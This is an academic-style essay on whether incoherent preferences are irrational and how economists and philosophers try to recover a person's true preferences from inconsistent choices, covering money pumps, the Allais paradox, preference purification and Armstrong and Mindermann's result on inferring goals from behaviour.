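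John Broome argued that requirements of structural rationality apply to combinations of attitudes. One such requirement is to intend to do what one believes one ought to do. Kiesewetter and Worsnip imagine Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. If the requirement applied to her intention alone, she would be rationally required to intend to do it. On Broome's version, she must either form the intention or drop the belief, and dropping the belief is obviously better. Critics reply that it makes sense to form an intention because one believes one ought to act, but it seems odd to drop a belief about what one ought to do merely because one doesn't intend to do it.

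A requirement like Broome's forbids the circular preferences among the three jobs but doesn't specify which preference to change, so it leaves open which job the ideal self would want. Kiesewetter and Worsnip mention an objection of this kind to theories like Smith's, which derive reasons from what people would want if they were coherent. If people can become coherent in many different ways, such a theory may not determine what they have reason to do.

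In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Niko Kolodny doubts that there is any reason to be coherent as such. Someone who expects rain normally does so because of the clouds, not because the belief would fit well with their other beliefs. Someone who holds two contradictory beliefs has a reason to drop whichever one the evidence doesn't support, and it is unclear what a further reason to avoid contradiction would add. Some philosophers answer that people need coherence to govern their own lives, or even to be agents at all. But the job-seeker is plainly an agent and seems able to govern their own life.

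Kolodny thinks coherence only appears to matter because incoherent people typically go against their own beliefs about what they have reason to do, so from their own point of view they are making a mistake. This explanation fits the people in Ohio who corrected violations of axioms they had accepted. But if someone sees that their three preferences form a circle and thinks all three are justified, it gives them no reason to correct any of them. *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality*, a reply by another philosopher, rejects Kolodny's explanation and defends a real role for norms of rationality.

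We can explain why coherence matters without adding a new kind of reason if we treat incoherence as a sign that at least one attitude is mistaken. The evidence can't support both a belief and its opposite, so anyone who holds both has at least one belief that the evidence doesn't support. But some attitudes clash even though each is fine by itself. Suppose I may either go to the supermarket or stay at home, and I can only get there by bike. Intending to go, believing that I need the bike, and not intending to ride it are each fine, but they don't fit together. The job-seeker may be in the same position. It is reasonable to prefer 54,000 and a long commute to 50,000 and a short one, and the other two preferences are also reasonable, so the incoherence may not show that any one preference is at fault.

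Cases like these favour the view Worsnip defends in *Fitting Things Together* (2021), that structural and substantive rationality are independent and neither reduces to the other. Against Kolodny, he argues that coherence can matter even without one general reason to be coherent. It is enough that there is a reason against each combination of attitudes that structural rationality forbids.

Worsnip has also proposed that incoherent attitudes are all hard for people to keep up when they are fully aware of them. For example, someone who admits that they must get on their bike now to go shopping today, but has no inclination to get on it or change their plans, doesn't really intend to go shopping. This account is persuasive for intentions, but less clearly so for preferences. In the Bonn experiment, many people who had violated transitivity stood by their choices after seeing them side by side.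 If those people understood the conflict and felt no pull to resolve it, Worsnip would have to say either that they didn't really have those preferences or that the preferences weren't incoherent. He could also reply that many of them were tired or never grasped the whole cycle of preferences.

### Does incoherence do any harm?

The psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig question the importance of coherence in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016). They argue that decisions should be judged by results such as health, wealth and accurate beliefs. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance to the opposite, is coherent. The South African government held a similar belief and delayed treatment, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

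Arkes and colleagues searched for evidence that incoherence harms people. Among 107 articles on money pumps and intransitivity, they found no case of a trader repeatedly exploiting a real person's circular preferences. They also found 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related inconsistencies, but only four tested whether the reversals left people worse off. In one of these experiments, people reversed their preferences 33% of the time before anyone exploited them. That rate halved after three rounds in which they lost money, and fell below 5% after nine. In 2011 the researchers also asked about 1,000 colleagues on a mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs. Those who replied suggested ten studies, only one of which seemed worth a closer look.

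Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence that incoherence harms people doesn't show that it is harmless. If only four articles in a thousand looked for harm, it isn't surprising that few found any. In the exploitation experiments, people lost little in the long run because they learned quickly. But they changed their behaviour because incoherence was costing them money, which is what a defender of the money-pump argument would expect. They may also have corrected their prices without changing their preferences.

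Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) compared coherence with accuracy directly by asking 125 academics, nearly all economists, about screening for prostate cancer. According to Arkes and colleagues, the correlation between the consistency and accuracy of their probabilities was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. The study is good evidence that coherent people can be badly misinformed. But it could hardly have shown incoherent beliefs leading to bad medical decisions, because the men's beliefs about the test did not explain whether they had taken it.

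The Dutch finding that more consistent households were wealthier, published after the 2011 survey, supports the opposite view. But people who are careful with figures may be both more consistent and better with money. Neither side has tested the claim that matters most for idealised-agent accounts, which is that people would do better by their own standards if they became more coherent and nothing else about them changed.

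### Describing the options more finely

Anyone who calls a person's choices incoherent must first decide which options count as the same. Arkes and colleagues adapt an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A fruit basket reaches a polite guest with one apple left, and he takes nothing. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. These choices violate the axiom of irrelevant alternatives, because adding a second apple makes him switch from taking nothing to taking an apple. But taking the last apple is rude and taking one of two is not, so his options differ in the two cases.

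Circular preferences can disappear in the same way. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This person thinks staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is visiting Rome. The preferences are no longer circular if staying at home when it is cowardly and staying at home when it is not count as separate options.

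Without some limit, redescribing options in this way would remove every violation of transitivity, so transitivity would no longer rule anything out. For example, we could treat job A when the alternative is B as a different option from job A when the alternative is C, and the job-seeker's preferences would no longer form a circle.

Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if a rational person could prefer one to the other. It can be rational to care about cowardice, so the mountaineering case involves no circle. But he thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about whether one has been money pumped, since the chance to keep the money is already gone. The job-seeker is an easier case because, by assumption, they care only about pay and travel time. Job A has the same pay and travel time whichever job they turn down for it, so the circle remains.

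Regret is a harder case. If people may take it into account, winning nothing after choosing B is worse than winning nothing after choosing D, and a person could make both Allais choices without violating independence. So whether one of the most studied violations in economics is really a violation depends on whether it is reasonable to care about regret.

That is awkward for subjectivists, because coherence looked like a demand they could make without telling anyone what to want. If Gustafsson is right, nobody can apply that demand without first deciding which concerns are reasonable, and Gustafsson accepts that this departs from purely formal decision theory. Subjectivists could instead let people decide for themselves which differences matter. Then the guest and the mountaineer are coherent, and so is anyone who sincerely says that job A is worse when they have turned down C for it.

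### Incoherent and incomplete preferences

Some people have too few preferences to form a circle. Imagine someone who can't decide between becoming a nurse and becoming a carpenter. If they were indifferent, an extra 100 a year for nursing would settle it. If it doesn't, they have what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap, which means that they neither prefer one option nor regard the two as equally good. Their preferences are incomplete, but none of them clash. (Not having thought about the question yet doesn't count as a gap, since the person might form a clear preference as soon as they compared the two.)

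Gustafsson argues that gaps are irrational too. Suppose a trader offers the person with the nursing job a swap to carpentry, and then a swap from carpentry back to the same nursing job with 100 less. The person has no preference against either swap, so they could accept both and end up worse off. But they don't have to accept, and a cautious person would refuse the first swap. Gustafsson therefore designs a longer series of offers in which caution leads the person to pay.

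That pump works only if someone with no preference between two options may rationally pick either, whatever they planned earlier. Gustafsson accepts that his argument would fail if people in this position ought to keep to their plans, but he doesn't see what would be irrational about dropping them. Sticking to a plan is much easier to defend for the would-be nurse, who never has to choose against a preference, than for the job-seeker, who had to turn down C while preferring it. The case for completeness is therefore weaker than the case against circles, which matters for Harsanyi, whose theorem requires preferences to be complete and free of circles.

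Gaps also interfere less than circles with the ideal self's role as an adviser. If the ideal self prefers both nursing and carpentry to selling insurance but can't rank them against each other, the person at least knows not to sell insurance. An ideal self with the job-seeker's circle can't recommend any of the three jobs without preferring another. Defenders of idealised-agent accounts therefore have a motive to rule out circles, whether or not circles are irrational, because otherwise the ideal self may have no answer to give. But their need for an answer isn't evidence that the person has one.

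## Can values be read off choices that contain mistakes?

If argument can't settle which of the job-seeker's preferences to discard, perhaps we can infer from the job-seeker's choices what they really value. But a choice depends both on what a person values and on how well they pursue it. A woman who keeps missing the gym may care little about fitness, or she may care a great deal and be bad at getting out of bed. Her attendance record is the same either way. To infer her values from it, we need to know which absences were mistakes, and we can't know that without already knowing her values.

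### Three ways to break the circle

The job-seeker prefers A to B and B to C because of the commute, and C to A because of the pay. If exactly one of these preferences is a mistake, there are three possibilities:

| Mistaken preference | Corrected ranking | Values that would explain the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | Each extra quarter of an hour of travel outweighs 2,000 in pay |
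| A over B | B, C, A | 35 minutes is bearable, but 50 is exhausting |
| B over C | C, A, B | 35 minutes is a nuisance, but 50 is hardly any worse |

All three sets of values are reasonable, and each fits two of the three choices. Someone who cared only about pay would rank the jobs C, B, A, so two of the choices would be mistakes. This explanation may be no less likely than the others, because a habit of overlooking small differences in pay would produce both mistakes.

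### The nearest consistent ranking

Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose to find the consistent ranking that is closest to a person's choices. For each choice, they count how many of the available options a candidate ranking places above the one the person took. If the ranking is right, the person passed over that many better options. They then average these counts over all the person's choices:

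average number of swaps = Σ f(S, a) × (number of options in S ranked above a)

Here f(S, a) is the share of observations in which the person faced the set of options S and took a. The swaps index is the lowest average for any ranking, and the swaps preference is the ranking that gives this average. Taking the worst of ten options counts nine times as much as taking the second best. Unlike the efficiency index and the money pump index, this measure doesn't need prices.

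If the job-seeker chooses once from each pair, the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each contradict one of the three choices, so each scores 1/3. The other three possible rankings score 2/3. The index is therefore 1/3, and three rankings tie for best, each with a different option at the top.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that ties almost never happen, because the slightest difference in frequency usually breaks them. But the ranking then depends on how often each pair was offered, which may have nothing to do with what the person values. Suppose the job-seeker, choosing as before, faces A and B ten times, B and C ten times, and A and C nine times. Ranking A above B above C contradicts only the nine choices of C over A, so the swaps preference puts A first. If B and C had been the pair offered nine times, it would have put C first.

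How often a person chooses an option is better evidence of what they prefer when their choices vary. Someone who takes tea over coffee on nine mornings out of ten probably prefers tea. Apesteguia and Ballester show that their method recovers the true ranking under many models of choice noise. But the job-seeker follows the same rule every time, so repeating the choices would not reveal which choice is wrong.

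### Keeping only what doesn't conflict

A more cautious approach is to leave some options unranked. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, proposes a rule that keeps a preference only if no third option conflicts with it. The transitive core ranks x at least as high as y if two conditions hold for every option z:

- If the person likes z at least as much as x, they also like z at least as much as y.
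- If the person likes y at least as much as z, they also like x at least as much as z.

The preference for A over B fails the first condition. The job-seeker likes C more than A, so they would also have to like C at least as much as B, but they prefer B. The other two preferences fail in the same way, so the transitive core doesn't rank any pair of the jobs. In an earlier version of the paper, Nishimura (2012) argues that keeping one preference in such a circle over another would go beyond the evidence. Leaving the options unranked is different from calling them equally good, which would be a definite claim about the person's values.

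Neither rule can do better here, because the circle is symmetrical. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, the three preferences stay the same. A rule that ignores names must therefore treat the three preferences alike, and it can't keep them all without keeping the circle. To choose a winner, we need to know more about the jobs or the person. For example, if the job-seeker hesitated for a long time between B and C but answered the other questions at once, we might reverse the preference for B over C. This assumes that people are most likely to be mistaken where their preferences are weakest, which is plausible for slips but less so when someone confidently applies a bad rule.

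The transitive core is more useful when the inconsistency is less symmetrical. Suppose someone cares only about pay but doesn't notice differences of less than 3,000. They are indifferent between 50,000 and 52,000, and between 52,000 and 54,000, but prefer 54,000 to 50,000. The rule ranks 54,000 above 52,000 because only the higher salary is noticeably better than 50,000. It ranks 52,000 above 50,000 because 54,000 is noticeably better than 50,000 but not than 52,000. The rule therefore recovers the full ranking by pay. Nishimura proves that this works in general for people who overlook small differences, if the options vary continuously over a wide enough range.

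The two rules can also disagree, as they do in the earlier example of the person who ranks the numbers from 0 to 101 with larger numbers first, but puts 0 above 101. If the person chooses once from each pair, the swaps index treats the odd preference as a slip and ranks all the numbers by size. The transitive core ranks the numbers from 1 to 100 but doesn't rank 0 or 101 against any other number. The odd preference looks like a slip because it contradicts a hundred others, but it may also be the one the person thought about most carefully.

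Nishimura shows that the transitive core is the only rule that meets six conditions. One is that the rule never ranks x at least as high as y if the person preferred y to x, and another is that it keeps any preference that isn't part of a circle. These conditions make sense for someone who wants to avoid unsupported conclusions, but they don't rule out mistakes in the preferences the rule keeps, since a person can be consistently wrong. If someone always prefers the glass of petrol because they think it is gin, that preference isn't part of a circle, so the rule keeps it.

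*The Rational Core of Preference Relations* (Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok, 2018) extends the idea to gambles. It keeps the largest part of a person's preferences that satisfies transitivity and independence and fits suitably with the rest. For someone who makes the usual Allais choices, the rule drops both preferences, because under independence each implies the opposite of the other. So the rule can't settle whether Savage was right to change his second choice instead of his first.

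### Rankings that choices never contradict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) avoid guessing at the values behind people's choices. They treat choices as a guide to what is good for a person simply because the person made them. They propose that x is better than y for someone who never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, perhaps because the options appear in a different order, neither counts as better.

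This test reproduces the circle if it is applied only to pairs of jobs. But the job-seeker must also choose when all three jobs are available, and whichever one they take breaks the circle. If they take A, they have chosen it while C was available, so C is no longer better than A. A is still better than B, and B is still better than C, so A is the only job with no better alternative. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any circle breaks in this way, as long as the evidence covers choices from every finite set of options.

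This test gives an answer only if we assume that the job-seeker's pick from the full list can't be improved on. If they had picked B, the test would have ranked B first. If they picked each of the three jobs on different days, it would not rank any of them. The job-seeker's rule was only for comparing two jobs, so we can't use it to predict what they would pick from the full list.

The proposal also implies that nobody can improve on any choice that counts as evidence. To allow for mistakes, Bernheim and Rangel set some choices aside. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before crossing the road, although traffic comes from the right. A visitor who steps in front of a car has overlooked it and doesn't want to be hit, so the decision to step out is a poor guide to what is good for them.

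Bernheim and Rangel count a choice as suspect if the person misunderstood which options were available or what they would lead to. A suspect choice is a mistake if it contradicts choices that aren't suspect. The evidence that a choice is suspect has to come from something other than the choices themselves, such as a test showing that the person didn't know a crucial fact, or an eye examination showing that they couldn't have read the instructions.

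This proposal handles Williams's gin drinker well, but the job-seeker hasn't misunderstood anything. If we learned that they had misread C's pay when comparing it with A, we could set that choice aside, and the other two would put A first. If they had misread the travel times when comparing B with C, the remaining choices would put C first. Which job ranked first would depend on evidence from outside the choices, and without such evidence, the proposal gives no reason to call any one of the three choices a mistake.

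Setting choices aside can add to the comparisons that survive but never remove any, so an analyst who wants definite answers has a motive to find mistakes. This is no great danger in the tourist's case. Bernheim and Rangel also set aside choices that addicts make when something reminds them of the drug, because they think repeated use disrupts the brain's system for forecasting rewards. Excluding these choices is more open to dispute, because we can't say the forecast is too high without judging what the drug is worth to the addict.

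They are also sceptical of simpler ways to decide which choices count. Someone might order fruit for tomorrow's lunch but take cake when lunch arrives. Temptation may distort the later choice, or people may appreciate cake properly only when it is in front of them. We could ask the person beforehand which choice should count, but they would be answering at a distance from the cake, as they were when they ordered the fruit. A choice between choices is therefore more evidence of the same kind, including in the experiments where researchers asked people which of their conflicting answers to change.

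Counting how often someone makes each choice doesn't settle which choices reflect their values either. There are many ways to count, and the person may think most clearly in a rare situation. This is also an objection to the swaps index, which gives more weight to more frequent choices.

### A theorem about behaviour and goals

All these methods start from a limited set of choices, but watching someone for longer would not solve the problem, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their paper comes from research on artificial intelligence, where engineers try to infer people's goals from their behaviour, but the theorem applies to any observer.

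They describe a person in three parts:

- The **policy**, π, specifies what the person would do in every possible situation.
- The **reward function**, R, represents the person's goals. It gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1.
- The **planner**, p, turns goals into behaviour, and includes all the person's skills, biases and errors.

A planner p and a reward function R fit a person with policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add nothing. Even so, for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that makes them fit. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

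Three explanations fit any behaviour whatsoever:

| | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for whatever the person does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Perverse | −1 for whatever the person does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| No goal | 0 for everything | Does what the person does, regardless of reward |

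On the first explanation, the job-seeker is perfectly rational, because they value taking A when the alternative is B and taking C when the alternative is A. Redescribing the options in this way can remove any circle in someone's preferences. On the second explanation, the job-seeker hates every job they choose and always picks the worse one. On the third, they choose out of habit and don't care about jobs at all.

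### Are the simpler explanations the right ones?

Scientists normally dismiss absurd explanations like these by preferring simpler ones that fit the same facts, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Suppose we have a program for the right pair of planner and reward function. A short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function gives the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs. So the shortest program for each absurd pair is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits.

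The right pair has an exact opposite, (−p, −R), in which the person has the reverse of their real goals and pursues them in exactly the wrong way. The two reversals cancel out, so this pair produces the same behaviour, and its description adds little more than two minus signs to that of the right pair. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes what a person wants from what they most want to avoid. These results assume a programming language in which such small operations are short, since someone could invent a language that writes the right pair as a single character.

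Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the right pair is longer than the absurd ones, though the theorem doesn't show this. They give several reasons. The right pair must specify in detail how people are biased. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, as Slovic and Tversky found with the Allais choices, and nobody has yet found a simple method for separating goals from errors. In a later talk, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to imply that people are fully rational and that every decision anyone ever made was the best one possible.

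Critics have replied that these reasons show only that the right pair is complicated, not that anything simpler produces the same behaviour. If people do act by pursuing goals with a biased planner, the shortest description of their behaviour may include those goals and biases. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the right one, because a program would have to construct them from it. Critics also point out that a similar argument seems to count against using simplicity to find the laws of nature, since a single law could state that exactly this history of the universe happens. Few people reject simplicity as a guide in physics for that reason.

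The analogy with physics is imperfect. Physicists want laws that predict what would happen in other circumstances, but a person's policy already covers every circumstance, so all the pairs that fit it predict the same behaviour. They differ only in which parts of that behaviour count as mistakes. The critics are right that the conjecture remains unproven. But even if the right pair is the shortest, it is only a few symbols shorter than its exact opposite, and a small change of programming language could reverse the order, so length is a weak basis for deciding what is good for someone.

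### Assumptions that would break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions that observation alone can't supply. These are assumptions about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A common one is that people usually choose what they value more, and that their errors are random. This rules out the perverse explanation and the one with no goal. But many errors are systematic. If people offer more for a box of chocolates whenever they have just thought of a high number, the random-error assumption implies that they value chocolates more at those moments. To avoid that conclusion, the observer must also assume that the number is irrelevant.

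An observer could instead assume that people are mostly sincere and well informed when they talk about what they want. A woman who skips the gym and says she wishes she had gone would then count as valuing fitness. Without that assumption, her remark is just more behaviour that the three absurd explanations also fit.

One could also look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want to win the money, and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the winning pair. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but either could lead her to call.

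If we could see that Alice calculated the odds from her cards and called because they favoured her, we would conclude that she wanted the money. If she ignored her cards, studied Bob's manner and called because she expected to lose, we would conclude that she wanted Bob. But to see either, we would need to know which process in her brain represented the chance of winning, and identifying that process also takes interpretation. Watching her play other hands would also help in practice, but only because we would assume that her goals stayed much the same and that she wasn't working against them.

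The theorem is therefore a serious problem for anyone who hopes to derive Harsanyi's true preferences from manifest ones by studying behaviour alone. It is less of a problem for Railton, because his A+ knows everything about A's psychology as well as A's behaviour. But A+ could use that knowledge to identify A's errors only if something in A's psychology counts as an underlying preference, and some economists and philosophers doubt that people have such preferences.

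## Is there a rational self beneath the errors?

Welfare economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which is difficult when those preferences contradict each other. Many respond by treating departures from the axioms as errors and working out what the person would have chosen without them, a practice called preference purification. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rely on it in *Nudge* (2008). They call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. The preferences left after removing the errors are the person's latent preferences, which closely resemble Harsanyi's true preferences.

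### Purifying the Allais choices

Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed one of the few precise methods in 2001. They had in mind someone like a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey. Their method assumes that people give each probability a psychological weight, which may differ from the probability itself. An economist estimates the patient's weights and utilities from the survey, keeps the utilities, and replaces the weights with the real probabilities. (The method also corrects for people's tendency to mind losses more than they value equal gains.)

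Suppose someone facing Allais's gambles assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 1 to winning 100 million francs and 1.2 to winning 500 million. They give a weight of 0.91 to a 99% chance, 0.20 to an 11% chance and 0.19 to a 10% chance. The value of a gamble is the weight they give to the chance of winning at least 100 million, plus 0.2 times the weight they give to the chance of winning 500 million.

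| Gamble | With the person's weights | With the real probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.91 + 0.19 × 0.2 = 0.948 | 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 1.01 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.19 + 0.19 × 0.2 = 0.228 | 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.12 |

This person chooses A and D, as many people do. After purification they would choose B and D, so their mistake was A. Savage, however, decided that his own mistake was D. If the utility of 500 million were 1.08, the person would still choose A and D, but purification would identify D as the mistake, as Savage did.

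The method gives a definite answer only because it assumes that the weights are errors. But people who face Allais's gambles know the probabilities, and would say 1% if we asked them how likely a 1% outcome was. They choose as if they had misjudged the odds, but that doesn't show that they did.

### An agent inside a shell

This objection belongs to a broader critique, which Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden defend in *'On the Econ within'* (2016). ("Econ" is Thaler and Sunstein's word for the perfectly rational people in economics textbooks.) According to the critique, purification treats a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell that gives the agent poor information, bungles its calculations and fails to carry out its decisions. Infante and colleagues don't think that economists literally believe this, but they argue that purification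 makes sense only if people have a capacity to form consistent preferences once nothing interferes, and that nobody has explained how this capacity works.

Their main example adapts a case from Thaler and Sunstein. At a cafeteria, Joe takes cake or fruit, whichever the manager has displayed more prominently. He doesn't care about the display itself. The manager would like to arrange the counter so that Joe gets what he really prefers, but it isn't clear which that is.

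Psychologists can explain Joe's choices without answering this question. A prominent display draws his attention to the cake, so he gives more weight to its taste. When the fruit is in front, the same process favours the fruit. Calling one pattern of attention correct and the other an error adds nothing to the explanation.

Real experiments raise the same problem. In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it for. They asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. The median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers, although both groups could leave with either a mug or the money. It seems unreasonable for the wording to matter so much, but we can't tell from that whether the sellers' figure was too high or the choosers' too low.

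The argument from psychology is weaker than it may seem, because a choice can have a psychological explanation and still be a mistake. A psychologist could explain why a child writes that 7 + 5 = 13 without mentioning that the answer is wrong, but it is still wrong by the standard of arithmetic. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices have an equally clear standard, and that someone who pays more than necessary for the same electricity because of a confusing tariff has made a mistake. So the critique depends on there being no such standard for choosing between cake and fruit.

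One candidate for the inner agent is slow, deliberate thinking, which some psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. But slow thinking evolved later and may mainly help with problems that fast thinking can't handle, so there is no obvious reason for it to produce a consistent ranking by itself. The experiments with philosophers also count against this candidate, because a delay and encouragement to reflect did not reduce the effect of the order of the cases on their judgments.

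### A flawless reasoner in the cafeteria

Sugden imagines SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but never makes a mistake. SuperReasoner has perfect memory, intelligence and self-control, and knows everything in every published source. If purification works, he should choose the same dessert wherever the manager puts it.

Perhaps he needn't. He might regard "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" as different options, but redescribing options that way would also excuse the job-seeker's circular preferences.

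In the more persuasive version of the argument, the position of the cake is irrelevant to its value. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these are different kinds of benefit, and his reasons may not determine how to trade one against the other. If they don't, he has a preferential gap between cake and fruit. Like Joe, he also feels inclined to take whichever is in front. If he follows that inclination, he breaks no rule of reasoning, because he never judges that the cake's position makes it better.

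Someone who accepts Gustafsson's case against preferential gaps will object that a perfectly rational person would have to rank the two. Infante and colleagues doubt this, because someone who always keeps what they already have can't lose money to a trader, even though no ranking of the options explains their behaviour. Even if the objection is right, SuperReasoner would have to choose a ranking arbitrarily, for example by deciding always to take fruit. The manager would have no way to know which option SuperReasoner had picked, and the choice would be no evidence of what Joe already preferred.

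### Joe in front of the mirror

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to the critique in 2016 by separating three complaints. The methodological complaint is that psychology gives no basis for attributing purified preferences to people. The evidential complaint is that we have little evidence of what these preferences are. The normative complaint is that policies should help people to choose instead of trying to satisfy purified preferences. The last two could be right even if everyone had latent preferences. Infante and colleagues answer that they are raising neither of those. They see no general reason to expect that consistent latent preferences exist.

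Hausman argued that we can sometimes identify a purified preference without imagining an inner agent. In his example, which Beck retells in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (2022), a woman cares about her health and knows that sugar binges are bad for it. She occasionally has them anyway and immediately regrets them. These ordinary facts about her suggest that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational.

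Infante and colleagues respond by describing Joe in more detail. He cares about his health and appearance, but also about small pleasures, and he thinks there is a time to be resolute and a time to be spontaneous. In the cafeteria he weighs all this and takes the cake. Later, no longer hungry and looking at his waistline in the mirror, he deeply regrets it. But if he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. If we asked him which Joe is the real one, his answer would probably depend on whether he was in the cafeteria or in front of the mirror.

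This shows that regret is weak evidence until we know whether the person would also have regretted the opposite choice. It doesn't refute Hausman's example, because some people may be like the woman and others like Joe.

Hausman later accepted much of the critique. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), he contrasts two mistakes. Gertrude, in *Hamlet*, drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned, much like Williams's gin drinker. Mary, who is nearly diabetic, takes a second helping of chocolate mousse and wishes the next morning that she hadn't. She knew what was in it and what it might do to her. She may have betrayed her values, or she may be a lover of good food who hasn't shaken off a strict upbringing. Behavioural economists have found that people often construct their preferences when they have to choose. If Mary did this, an economist who purifies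 her preferences may be inventing a ranking she never had.

Hausman now judges Mary's second helping by rules of thumb about what is good for most people: fruit is healthier than mousse, health is good, and mousse has no other important advantage. This approach may be enough for a cafeteria manager, who can put the fruit in front and leave everyone free to take the mousse. But it no longer tries to find the error by looking at Mary's own preferences, so a theory that bases her good on what she would want can't use it as a defence.

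### Desires in place of latent preferences

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, looks for a way to respect a person's own point of view without relying on latent preferences. She argues that there are problems with both ways of understanding such preferences. If they are actual states of mind that people fail to act on, everyone who makes the Allais choices is acting against their own better judgement, which is hard to believe. If they are hypothetical preferences that the person would have under better conditions, they may have little to do with the person's present interests. Thoma might never want to read or learn again if she knew everything, but we can't infer anything from this about whether she should read now.

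Her solution starts from people's desires for features of the options, such as taste, healthiness and low cost. These desires define a person's interests, and a preference between two snacks is a judgement about which serves those interests better. People can get these judgements wrong by their own standards. A vegetarian with a sweet tooth may refuse a mince pie because she wrongly thinks it contains meat. Her desires haven't changed, so we can correct her choice without supposing that she preferred the pie all along.

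A person's desires may not settle every choice. Someone who wants snacks to be tasty, healthy and cheap might have to choose between a snack that is tasty and healthy but expensive, one that is tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and one that is healthy and cheap but bland. If her desires are too imprecise to rank these, there is no correct ranking for an economist to recover.

Thoma therefore defends Bernheim and Rangel's test. On this test, a customer who never takes liquorice, wherever it is on the counter, is better off with the other snacks. But if her choice between chocolate and a banana depends on the display, neither counts as better for her. Unless there is strong evidence that she misunderstood something, Thoma treats both choices as acceptable ways to balance her desires. So the test doesn't require a rational agent inside her or assume that a flawless reasoner would ignore the display.

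In a 2021 reply, Sugden argues that Thoma has only moved the problem from choices to desires. What matters to people may also change with their surroundings, because things seem more important when people are thinking about them. Joe's desire for health may be stronger when he is in front of the mirror. If so, there are no settled desires to act as the standard.

This is a serious objection to Thoma's explanation of why the test works, but a less serious one to the test itself. If Joe turns down liquorice when he is hungry, when he is full and after looking in the mirror, we needn't know which of his shifting desires are the real ones, since all of them lead to the same choice. However, the more situations we observe him in, the fewer comparisons will hold across all of them.

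Sugden also doubts that economists can separate people's desires from their factual errors as neatly as the test requires. Bernheim and two colleagues asked people to value investments described in two ways, such as 100 growing to 200 in ten years, or 100 earning 7.2% a year, compounded, for ten years. These are almost the same investment, but someone who forgets that interest earns interest will expect the second to pay only 172. The researchers therefore trusted the valuation based on the final payout. Sugden replies that a payout and a rate of return are like two languages, neither more correct than the other, and that people without financial training may not calculate a final sum at all. Someone who expects 172 has a false belief to correct, but if they simply thought that 7.2% sounded attractive, it is much less clear what they would have chosen without the error.

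### A more coherent version of the person

Beck defines someone's purified preferences as those of the closest version of that person who is structurally rational, meaning that their attitudes fit together. The definition includes no claim about how anyone reasons, and Beck defends purification by denying that it has to recover anything from inside the person. He compares it to tidying a room, whereas on the inner-agent picture it would be more like peeling an onion.

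In Hausman's example, the woman intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and believes that the choice is up to her. If she also intends to have cake, her attitudes are incoherent. She could become coherent by intending to have fruit instead, or by keeping her intention to have cake and giving up her intention to stay healthy. Each is a single change, so counting changes may not show whether the version of her who chooses fruit or the one who chooses cake is closer to her actual self.

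Beck breaks such ties with general knowledge about what is good for people, such as the fact that health usually is. He can do this because he treats purified preferences as evidence of a person's good, following an earlier proposal by Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson. If the preferences were what made something good for her, as many idealised-agent accounts hold, there would be no further evidence to consult, and Beck accepts that the tie would then remain. Treating them as evidence also answers the complaint that they are merely hypothetical, because the preferences of an orderly version of the woman can be evidence of what is good for her even if she never has them.

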